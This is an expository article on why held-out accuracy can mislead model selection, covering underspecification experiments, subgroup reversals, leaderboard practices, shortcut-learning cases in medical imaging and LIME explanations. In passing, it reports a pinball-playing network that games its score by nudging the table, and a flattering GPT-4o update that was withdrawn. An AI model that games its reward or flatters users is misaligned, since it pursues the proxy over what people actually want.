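One experiment used 50 separately trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Their accuracy on ImageNet had a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. If those scores were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst copies would be about 11 points apart. The standard deviation was smaller on other tests, at 0.8 points on images with altered contrast and 0.2 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual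 positions and settings.

A copy's ImageNet score was a poor guide to its performance on these tests. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. A value ρ can be converted into the chance that the higher-scoring of two random models is also the better one on the second test. If both scores are normally distributed, that chance is

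1/2 + arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6)) / π.

When ρ = 0.22, the model with the higher held-out score also does better on the second test about 57% of the time. The researchers also trained 30 copies of a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images. Its ImageNet accuracy was 86.2%, and the correlation between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy was 0.47, which raises the figure to about 66%. Scale did not remove the problem, since these copies varied more on ObjectNet than copies of the smaller model did.

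The results for language were similar. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on general text five times, then trained each of the five versions 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models had accuracies between 83.4% and 84.4% on the usual test. The 12 stress tests included spelling mistakes, added negations, and pairs of sentences that shared many words although neither followed from the other. The rank correlations between stress test scores and the usual score ranged from −0.07 to 0.43. Picking the model with the higher usual score from a pair would therefore have given the one that did better on a stress test between about 48% and 65% of the time, depending on the test.

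The same approach showed that the models differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. In a task that requires working out whom a pronoun refers to, 100 BERT models were all between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The wording of each sentence was enough to settle the answer, but the models' treatment of "he" and "she" still correlated with the share of women in different occupations, by 0.26 to 0.51 depending on the model. Models with weak stereotypes were about as accurate as the others, so a team that knew to look for this could have chosen a better model without losing much accuracy.

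The held-out score barely distinguished the models in these experiments, so it would be an exaggeration to say that it picked the wrong one. In the ImageNet experiment, the copies' accuracies varied about as much as they would by chance. On ObjectNet they varied more than that, so some copies really were better there. The experiments measure what happens when a team chooses a model because of a meaningless lead. They can't show how often a model with a lead of several points turns out to be worse.

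### Groups on which the ranking reverses

A model can do better on average in a new setting but worse for many of the people there. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 710 to 4,200 models for each of several tasks and tested them on data from a new source. The table gives the correlations between held-out accuracy and accuracy on all the new data. The last column applies the formula above to the rank correlation.

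| Task and new source | Models trained | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation | Pairs in the wrong order, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, other identity groups | 710 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 14% |
| Chest X-rays, new institution | 1,800 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 18% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 19% |
| Objects, sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 2,804 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 26% |
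| Objects, another photo collection | 4,200 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Animals, new camera location | 2,980 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 29% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 33% |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and a few very bad models can raise it greatly. That is probably why the photo collection has an ordinary correlation of 0.95 but a rank correlation of only 0.61. The rank correlation is more relevant for choosing a model. The percentages in the last column are rough because the scores are clearly not normally distributed, but they suggest that the score puts a substantial minority of pairs in the wrong order.

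The researchers then searched the new data for subsets on which models with higher held-out accuracy tend to have lower accuracy. Their method, OODSelect, uses a given subset size and a record of which examples each model gets right. It found a subset of 50,000 of the 71,433 chest X-rays on which the correlation between the two accuracies was −0.83. The researchers counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The largest reversed subsets covered about three quarters of the X-rays and about half of the comments, but only 6% of the sketches.

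Someone who searches for a subset of the test data that reverses the ranking of two models can often find one, even if neither model has learned a shortcut. Suppose model A is right on 85 of 100 cases and model B on 80. Both are right on 75, only A on 10, only B on 5, and neither on 10. If we remove the 10 cases that only A got right, B leads by 80 to 75 on the remaining 90.

Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this mainly by using one group of models to find the subset and a separate group to measure the correlation on it, so the reversal had to hold for models that played no part in the search. They also kept each family of models within one group, in case related models made the same mistakes. This weakened the negative correlation in the X-ray task but did not eliminate it. Random subsets of the X-rays showed the usual positive correlation once they were reasonably large. The images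 that models most often got wrong gave correlations that were mostly near zero or only moderately negative, so the subsets found by the search were not simply collections of hard or mislabelled images.

These checks make it unlikely that the search found the X-ray reversal by chance, but the evidence is weaker elsewhere. The researchers report that their conclusions hold with rank correlations, but their full results include two exceptions. On the largest reversed subset for hospital 5, the ordinary correlation is −0.62 and the rank correlation is 0.28. On the largest reversed subset for the sketches, they are −0.30 and 0.35. In both cases, a few unusual models may be producing the apparent reversal.

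Another limitation is that the researchers held back models but not images, so they did not test whether a rule found on half of the X-rays could pick out the affected patients in the other half. Patients in the X-ray subset were somewhat more likely to have one category of pleural condition (a problem in the lining of the lungs), at 68% against 61% for all patients at the institution. That difference is real but too small to let a radiologist say in advance which patients the higher-scoring model would fail. When the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart in the object and animal datasets, the answers were inconsistent, and prior knowledge is unlikely to catch a shortcut that nobody can describe.

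MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article about the study, quotes co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The study's correlations don't establish that, because even at a correlation of −0.3, the higher-scoring of two random models would still do better on the subset about 40% of the time. Salaudeen and colleagues also softened their main claim. They wrote in the preprint that the positive overall correlation "is often" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples, but changed this to "can be" in the conference abstract.

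The reversal matters most to a team that cares about particular groups of patients. For a hospital that wants the most correct diagnoses overall, the average is the right measure, and the higher-scoring X-ray model usually did better on it.

### Too few telling cases, and too many tries

Even a team that knows about a shortcut may not have the data to choose the right model. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for correcting image classifiers that rely on shortcuts. Researchers usually choose each method's settings using a validation set. Earlier evaluations often used validation sets with plenty of examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Delzer and Bender made such examples very scarce, as they often are in medicine, and found that this made the choice of models and settings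 unreliable.

Suppose the validation set contains only five images in which the shortcut fails. One setting produces a model that is right on 80% of such images, and another produces one that is right on 60%. If the errors are independent, the worse model will score higher on the five images about 14% of the time and tie about 21% of the time. The average over the whole validation set doesn't help identify the better model, because the shortcut works on nearly all the images.

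In the same study, correction methods that used explanations of the model generally did better than those that did not. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which alters images just enough to change the model's answer and adds them to the training data. This is evidence that explanations can help repair a model, but it doesn't show whether they help someone choose between finished models. Scarce validation data would make that choice difficult to check too.

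Language model scores can also mislead when companies choose which ones to publish. The website Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some companies could test several versions there privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied independently, the highest score would be, on average, about two standard errors above the true value.

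A company that does this may still release its best version, since real differences also affect the votes. The practice mainly harms people comparing companies, because a model picked from 27 tries appears next to a rival that had only one. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many versions each company tried. This is a reason to doubt small leads on a public leaderboard, even without knowing how the models work.

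### Scores set against a different goal

The studies so far compare one measure of accuracy with another. Others compare predictive accuracy with something else that people wanted from the model.

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang et al., 2009) compared held-out scores with human judgments of topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. Researchers usually judged these models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to documents it has not seen. But people often use topic models to browse or summarise a collection, so the themes need to make sense. Chang and colleagues tested this by asking people to find the word from a different theme in lists like "violin, flute, tax, cello, drum, trumpet", which is easy if the other words form a coherent theme. Models with better held-out likelihood sometimes had less meaningful themes.

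This experiment shows that a team whose goal is readable themes should measure readability. The intruder test gives a score that the team can compute for every candidate model, instead of relying on one expert's impression. Human judgement defined success in this experiment, so the results do not show that people can foresee which model will predict better.

In science, the goal is often to learn how the data came about. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, studied flexible models of brain cell activity. They found that many models predicted the data equally well but did not match the correct account of the underlying process. The model that generalised best could contain features that were only noise. They therefore fitted models to two samples of the data and kept the features that appeared in both, since noise should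 differ between samples. This method doesn't need expert knowledge of the right answer, but it would not remove a flaw that both samples shared.

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) measured how often the correct model predicts best when it is among the candidates. Psychologists had shown people three photographs at a time and asked them to pick the odd one out, collecting 4.7 million answers. Researchers use such answers to judge which artificial neural network represents objects most as people do. They adjust each network's internal description of each photograph with a fitted table of weights, then predict that the odd one out is the photograph left after pairing the two most similar. The network with the most accurate predictions on held-out photographs is then a candidate explanation of human perception.

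Nobody knows which model is correct for real people, so Avitan and Golan simulated them. They first fitted 20 networks to the human answers and added enough randomness to match human disagreement. Then they used one network to generate artificial answers, fitted all 20 to those answers from scratch, and checked whether the network that had generated them scored highest. They repeated this 600 times for each amount of data, using each network in turn as the source. The correct network scored highest less than 80% of the time, even with millions of answers.

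Random guessing would have picked the correct network only 5% of the time, so the held-out score was very informative. But it still picked the wrong network more than one time in five, even under favourable conditions. In a real study, there may be no correct model among the candidates. More data helped at first and then stopped helping, and the mistakes systematically favoured some networks over others. Avitan and Golan traced the mistakes mainly to the fitted weights, which let different networks produce similar predictions. A stricter comparison would make the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting the human answers.

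### How often to doubt the score

These studies don't support a single rate of failure. Researchers often choose benchmark datasets with a known shift, which probably makes failures look more common than they are in ordinary use. On the other hand, the studies mostly compare all pairs of models, including many in which one is obviously poor. Choosing between a team's two best candidates is harder than choosing between the average pair. Nobody has drawn a representative sample of real deployments and counted how often the team picked the wrong model.

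The results still support rough starting estimates. If the new cases will come from nearly the same source as the held-out cases, and the lead is much larger than sampling noise, the chance of a wrong ranking may be only 1% or 2%. This is below the careful judge's break-even rate in the earlier example, so the team should keep the higher-scoring model unless the objection is unusually specific and well supported.

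In a new hospital or a new place, held-out scores put perhaps one in seven to one in three pairs of models in the wrong order. These figures aren't direct estimates of q, the share of choices in which the leader's suspect feature fails, because many of the reversals will be small and a model can lose its lead for reasons unrelated to the feature someone noticed. But they suggest that failure is common enough for a good judge's objection to be worth hearing, particularly if the possible loss is large.

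When two models' held-out scores differ by a fraction of a point, an expert's preference is useful even if it is only slightly better than chance. But it may be no better than chance if the models differ in ways the expert can't see.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods that try to predict a model's performance in a new setting from unlabelled cases, using signals such as the model's confidence or how often several models agree. The tests covered 1,444 models and 29 datasets with some kind of shift. Most of the methods did well when the shift was an artificial corruption such as added noise, but they generally failed on natural shifts such as a new camera location or a different group of people. Natural shifts matter most in practice, so a team without labels from the new setting can't yet rely on these methods to judge when to distrust the held-out score.

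## Documented cases of high-scoring models that had learned the wrong thing

Comparisons of many models show how often held-out scores mislead, but they rarely identify the feature responsible. Researchers have identified it in a handful of cases, some by reading the model or an explanation of it, and others by testing the model on outside data or checking its results for separate groups of patients.

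### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Treating low-risk patients at home is cheaper and often safer, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. On one of the project's datasets, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the team judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression.

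The warning had come from another model, a set of readable rules less accurate than the networks. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked its doctors about this. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma paid attention to their breathing and sought help early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often directly to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

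The networks' score was accurate, but it measured the wrong thing for this decision. The models estimated

P(death | history and test results, usual care),

whereas a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know

P(death | history and test results, treatment at home).

For people with asthma, outcomes under usual care differ greatly from outcomes at home, and the data contained little evidence about the latter because so few of them had stayed at home. Caruana points out that the same predictions would suit an insurer deciding how much money to set aside, since the insurer wants to know what happens under usual care.

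The team assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern, because the rules came from the same data, but nobody examined the networks to check. The team knew several ways to correct the problem, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients. It worried more about what else the networks might have learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive such prompt treatment that they appeared to be at low risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see the weight on asthma and change it.

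The flaw was in the data and probably in every model, so the team did not spot a flawed model and choose a sound one, as people often tell it. Medical knowledge alerted the team to this kind of flaw, and the team sacrificed as much as nine points of AUC for a model in which it could find and correct other such flaws.

### A model that doctors can edit

By 2015, a readable model no longer required that sacrifice, at least on this task. Caruana and colleagues returned to another of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. They fitted a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, and then added terms for some pairs of features. They call this a GA2M:

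g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ sets the average risk, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is the additional effect of features i and j combined. Logistic regression is the special case with only straight-line curves and no pairs. The algorithm fits the single-feature curves first, then adds pairs that explain the remaining errors. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which with the 46 single features made 56 terms.

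Anyone can plot each single-feature term as a graph and each pair as a heat map, and read off what each term adds to a patient's risk. An average risk of about 10% corresponds to log odds of −2.2. The model adds about 0.35 to the log odds for a patient aged 86 and at least 1 for a temperature above 41.5°C. An otherwise average patient with both has log odds of about −0.85, which is a 30% chance of dying.

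Editing a term changes its contribution without changing the other graphs. If having asthma subtracts 0.5 from the log odds of a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, the model predicts 6%. The prediction returns to 10% if a doctor deletes the asthma term, and rises to 15% if the doctor redraws it to add 0.5. The doctor has to decide how large the corrected effect should be, because the data contain too few untreated asthma patients to estimate it.

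On 4,352 test patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) 0.846, and the GA2M 0.858. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.01, but comparisons between the models are more precise because they were tested on the same patients. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the GA2M, with a margin of 0.015, roughly matched them.

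Expert knowledge reduced accuracy in one part of the project. Doctors had divided age and other continuous measurements into ranges they considered medically meaningful, for use in models that could not handle continuous values. When Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on these ranges instead of letting it fit curves to the original measurements, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The asthma pattern appeared again in the GA2M, along with others that the 1990s team had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death, and Caruana's later account also lists heart disease. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before editing the terms. If their suspicion was correct, the 1990s team had been right to fear hidden patterns.

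Other strange features were harder to interpret. Predicted risk did not vary for heart rates between 40 and 120 because the dataset contained no such values. It apparently recorded normal heart rates as zero. Predicted risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the sample. A doctor could invent a plausible reason for either jump, so having one is weak evidence that the pattern is real.

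Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the model's held-out score, because the asthma patients in the test set died less often. A team that edited the model and then chose between the two versions by AUC might go back to the unedited one.

In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. This is an experienced researcher's impression, not a count, but one of his examples shows why such errors should be common. If a hospital gives a daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition, its records contain no evidence of what would happen to those patients without it.

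### The tag on the horse photographs

Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's face, and could not answer when he could not see it.

The best-known example in machine learning also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers, a deep neural network and a model that used an older technique called Fisher vectors, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses and several other classes. The researchers then made heat maps by working backwards from a model's output and dividing it among the pixels, so that the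 pixels' scores added up to the output.

For some horse pictures, the network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other model's highlighted the bottom left corner, where a tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which was distinctive to horses. Nobody had noticed the tags in the dataset, which people seldom look through in full.

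The researchers checked the explanation by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's prediction of "horse" but barely affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse". Anyone could see that the tag was irrelevant, so someone choosing between the two models for use on other photographs would have had good reason to prefer the network.

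But the network had also learned a shortcut, identifying some aeroplanes by the borders of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this with SpRAy, a tool they built to sort a model's heat maps into groups of similar ones, so that a person can review a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. The images had to be square, so the researchers had padded the edges, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue from the sky. They had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this. Someone who chose the network after looking at a few sensible heat maps of horses would not have known about the shortcut.

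Heat maps can also show behaviour that is wrong only for some purposes. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a network that scored better than people at an Atari pinball game did not use the flippers. It repeatedly nudged the table to keep the ball passing over a high-scoring switch, which a real pinball machine would have penalised. The strategy is good if the goal is to get the highest score in that version of the game.

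### X-rays that identified the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Tests on outside data exposed a flaw in the networks. One trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

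The model's AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It scored higher on the combined set because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images but only 20% of the others. Ranking images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each.

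To test whether this difference was responsible, the researchers created five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in each set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | Held-out AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
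| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The models' ranking on the Indiana data is the exact reverse of their ranking on held-out data. The result is imprecise because the Indiana data contain only 39 pneumonia images, and because each model's held-out set had its own division of cases, so the held-out scores do not come from a common test. Still, it shows how a shortcut can raise a model's held-out score while making the model worse elsewhere.

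In the original comparison, however, a team that chose by held-out AUC would still have picked the model that did best in Indiana. That model, trained on data from both hospitals, had a higher AUC there than the networks trained on Mount Sinai (0.756) or NIH (0.725) alone, though the margins are uncertain with so few cases. The model's held-out AUC greatly exaggerated how well it would do in Indiana.

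A radiologist looking for the shortcut would have found part of it. Technicians place a metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and heat maps showed that the hospital-recognising network used it. But most regions of an image were enough alone to identify it as an NIH image, so covering the marker would not have solved the problem. A network could also identify which of two Mount Sinai departments had taken a portable X-ray. The researchers did not notice until they later reviewed the images by hand that the departments used different manufacturers' scanners and that one department's images had inverted colours.

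Once someone has identified a suspect feature, developers can try to train a model to ignore it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this with view position, meaning whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The resulting model did better than the standard one on data from an outside hospital.

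### Detecting COVID-19 by the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately, but they had often taken the positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models in the same way, with 408 positive images collected mainly from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. A model could therefore predict the label perfectly from any consistent difference between the two sources.

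DeGrave and colleagues also built models from a second dataset of images from one region of Spain. On held-out images, the two sets of models had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995. When they tested each set on the other dataset, the AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts because its positive and negative images came from similar sources, but the outside test contradicted this.

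Heat maps made to explain the models' predictions sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-and-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. The researchers then swapped the markers between a COVID-positive image and a negative one. Adding the positive image's marker to the negative image raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much less effect. The reverse swap lowered the positive image's log odds from 10.0 to 4.4, which is still a 99% probability, so the model also used other features.

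The study examined new models rather than the published ones. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that researchers usually share directions for making a model rather than the model itself, and that the same directions can produce a range of models. The team therefore made and audited hundreds of variants. Changing the architecture had little effect, but changing the data had a large one. DeGrave and Janizek advised that each hospital contribute both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians help identify likely shortcuts. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and shortcut learning was a major reason.

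Testing a model on data from a new hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model could use sex to raise its score in both.

Zech and colleagues give a clearer example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is easy to see in an X-ray. A model that learned to look for drains might score well at every hospital but miss the patients who haven't been treated yet. Testing it at more hospitals would not reveal the problem, but a doctor who saw the drain highlighted would understand it immediately.

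Some shortcuts are too subtle for people to see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one specific difference between positive and negative images. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. This method doesn't require anyone to notice something unusual in an image, but someone has to decide which differences the networks should detect.

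### Health costs in place of health

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, these tools process about 200 million people a year, which gives this case the largest reach. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one such algorithm at a large hospital and found the problem by comparing groups of patients.

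The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of predicted risk, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

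The error was in choosing costs as the target, and an explanation of the algorithm's predictions might not have exposed it. Race was not an input, and the inputs the algorithm did use, such as diagnoses, medications and past costs, are sensible for predicting future costs. Someone who knew about unequal access to care could have objected to that target before anyone trained a model.

The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data to measure how much the choice of prediction target mattered. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and one predicted active chronic conditions. The top 3% of patients ranked by the first model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the third model. But 26.7% of the third model's top patients were Black, compared with 14.1% of the first model's. A team choosing the model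 that best predicted costs would have chosen the first.

Doctors did little to correct the bias. They decided which patients with moderately high scores to enrol, and could see additional information from the patients' records. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%. These doctors were judging patients rather than models, but the result suggests that expert review won't necessarily make up for a bad target.

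The algorithm's maker confirmed the bias on national data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The maker worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs and health, which reduced one measure of bias by 86% (HealthExec reports 84%). The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a more recent case of a misleading proxy. People again noticed the problem from the model's behaviour rather than from an explanation.

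### The missing comparisons

Case reports can't show how often people are right to suspect a model. Researchers publish the failures they find, so shortcuts that nobody noticed are missing from the record. False alarms are mostly missing too, because few people write a paper about a strange feature that turned out to be harmless. The careful judge and the jumpy judge in the earlier example both catch 80% of the bad models, so they would produce the same published successes, even though following the careful judge improves a team's choices and following the jumpy one makes them worse.

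The flaws were also harder to spot than they seem in hindsight. The dataset had been public for years before anyone pointed out the source tag, even though the tag obviously has nothing to do with horses. Zech and colleagues had the inverted X-rays but did not notice the colours until a network had separated the departments perfectly.

Nobody in the pneumonia project compared patients' outcomes under the chosen model, logistic regression, with what they would have been under the rejected neural networks. The networks might have led doctors to send home people with asthma who needed treatment. But logistic regression may have led doctors to send home other people who needed treatment, because it ranked patients' risk less accurately. Its AUC of 0.77 means that when it compared a patient who died with one who survived, it rated the survivor as higher risk in 23% of pairs, against 14% for the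 networks. Only a trial of both models could have established which did more harm and how closely doctors would have followed either.

None of these teams inspected two finished models, chose the lower-scoring one because of what they saw, and then confirmed that it worked better in practice.

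## Experiments in which people choose between two models

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues ran an experiment on the choice that is missing from the documented cases. They showed people explanations of two finished classifiers, asked which would do better in the real world, and checked the answers against new data. Most people picked the better classifier even though it had the lower held-out score. Later experiments mostly used pairs of models with less obvious flaws, and people's success ranged from very good to no better than guessing.

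### How LIME builds an explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues made their explanations with LIME, which deletes words at random and fits a small linear model to the resulting changes in the classifier's output. For each text, it makes several thousand variants, gives more weight to those closest to the original, and allows the linear model to use at most K words. Formally, it looks for the explanation ξ(x) that solves

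ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, Πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

Here f is the classifier, x is the text and G is the set of linear models that LIME could use as an explanation. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. It is zero if g uses K words or fewer and infinite otherwise. L measures how badly g imitates the classifier near the original text:

L(f, g, Πₓ) = Σ Πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this sum, z is a variant of the text, and z′ is that variant written as a list with a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word deleted. The weight is Πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. Trying every set of K words would take too long, so LIME selects the words with the lasso, a standard statistical method, and then fits their weights by least squares.

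For an invented example, take a message that contains the words "Posting" and "church", and ignore the rest of it. Suppose the classifier gives these probabilities that the writer is an atheist:

| Words left in the message | Probability of "atheism" | Weight of the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.70 | 1 |
| "Posting" only | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| "church" only | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.1 |

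The best-fitting linear model gives "Posting" a weight of +0.48 and "church" a weight of −0.22. If K were 1, LIME would show only "Posting". Deleting "Posting" from the full message lowers the probability by 0.50, but deleting it when "church" is already deleted lowers it by only 0.40. No linear model can match both figures, so LIME fits the first more closely because it comes from variants closer to the original message. If all four variants counted equally in the fit, "Posting" would have received +0.45.

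LIME treats images the same way, except that it greys out patches instead of deleting words. To check whether its explanations were faithful to the model, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models that used no more than ten words for any one review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME's explanations included over 90% of those words. People can interpret such simple models without LIME, though, and the result may not hold for complicated ones.

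### Choosing which cases to show

Someone comparing two models can read only a few explanations, so the choice of cases matters. Ribeiro and colleagues' method for this is the submodular pick. It starts from a table W with a row for each case and a column for each word, where Wᵢⱼ is the size of word j's weight in the explanation of case i. The importance of a word is

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ),

so a word that helps to explain many cases counts for more. The coverage of a set of cases V is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

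c(V, W, I) = Σⱼ 1[some case i in V has Wᵢⱼ > 0] × Iⱼ

The bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. The aim is to find the set of at most B cases with the greatest coverage, where B is the number a person is willing to read. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the algorithm adds one case at a time, choosing the case that raises coverage most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage because coverage is "submodular", meaning that a case never adds more to a large set than it would have added to a smaller set inside it.

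Suppose LIME has explained four messages and every word it lists has a weight of 1. The first two explanations both list "Posting" and "Host". The third lists "Posting" and "Keith", the name of someone who posted often, and the fourth lists "church" and "belief". The importance of "Posting" is √3, or about 1.73, that of "Host" is about 1.41, and the other words each have an importance of 1. The algorithm picks the first message, which covers a total importance of 3.15. The second message would then add nothing, the third would add 1 and the fourth would add 2. A person with time for two messages therefore sees the first and the fourth, and does not see that the classifier also relies on "Keith". When B is small, a shortcut that affects few cases is easy to miss.

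### A program in place of the judge

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested the procedure with a program that imitated a human judge. Their models had to classify 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews as positive or negative, and they added ten artificial features to each set. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other, so its presence doubled the odds of the second class. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of the reviews in each class, so it no longer helped to predict the class.

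They then trained pairs of 30-tree random forests until they had two whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. Validation accuracy was therefore no help in choosing between them. The program examined B explanations for each forest and marked any planted features in them as untrustworthy. It then counted the predictions that depended on the marked features and chose the forest with fewer such predictions.

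Over 800 runs, the program chose the better forest most often when it used LIME with the submodular pick. The pick helped most when the program received only a few reviews. LIME also consistently beat a "greedy" method, which removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. Another method, based on a global approximation of the model, did only slightly better than guessing.

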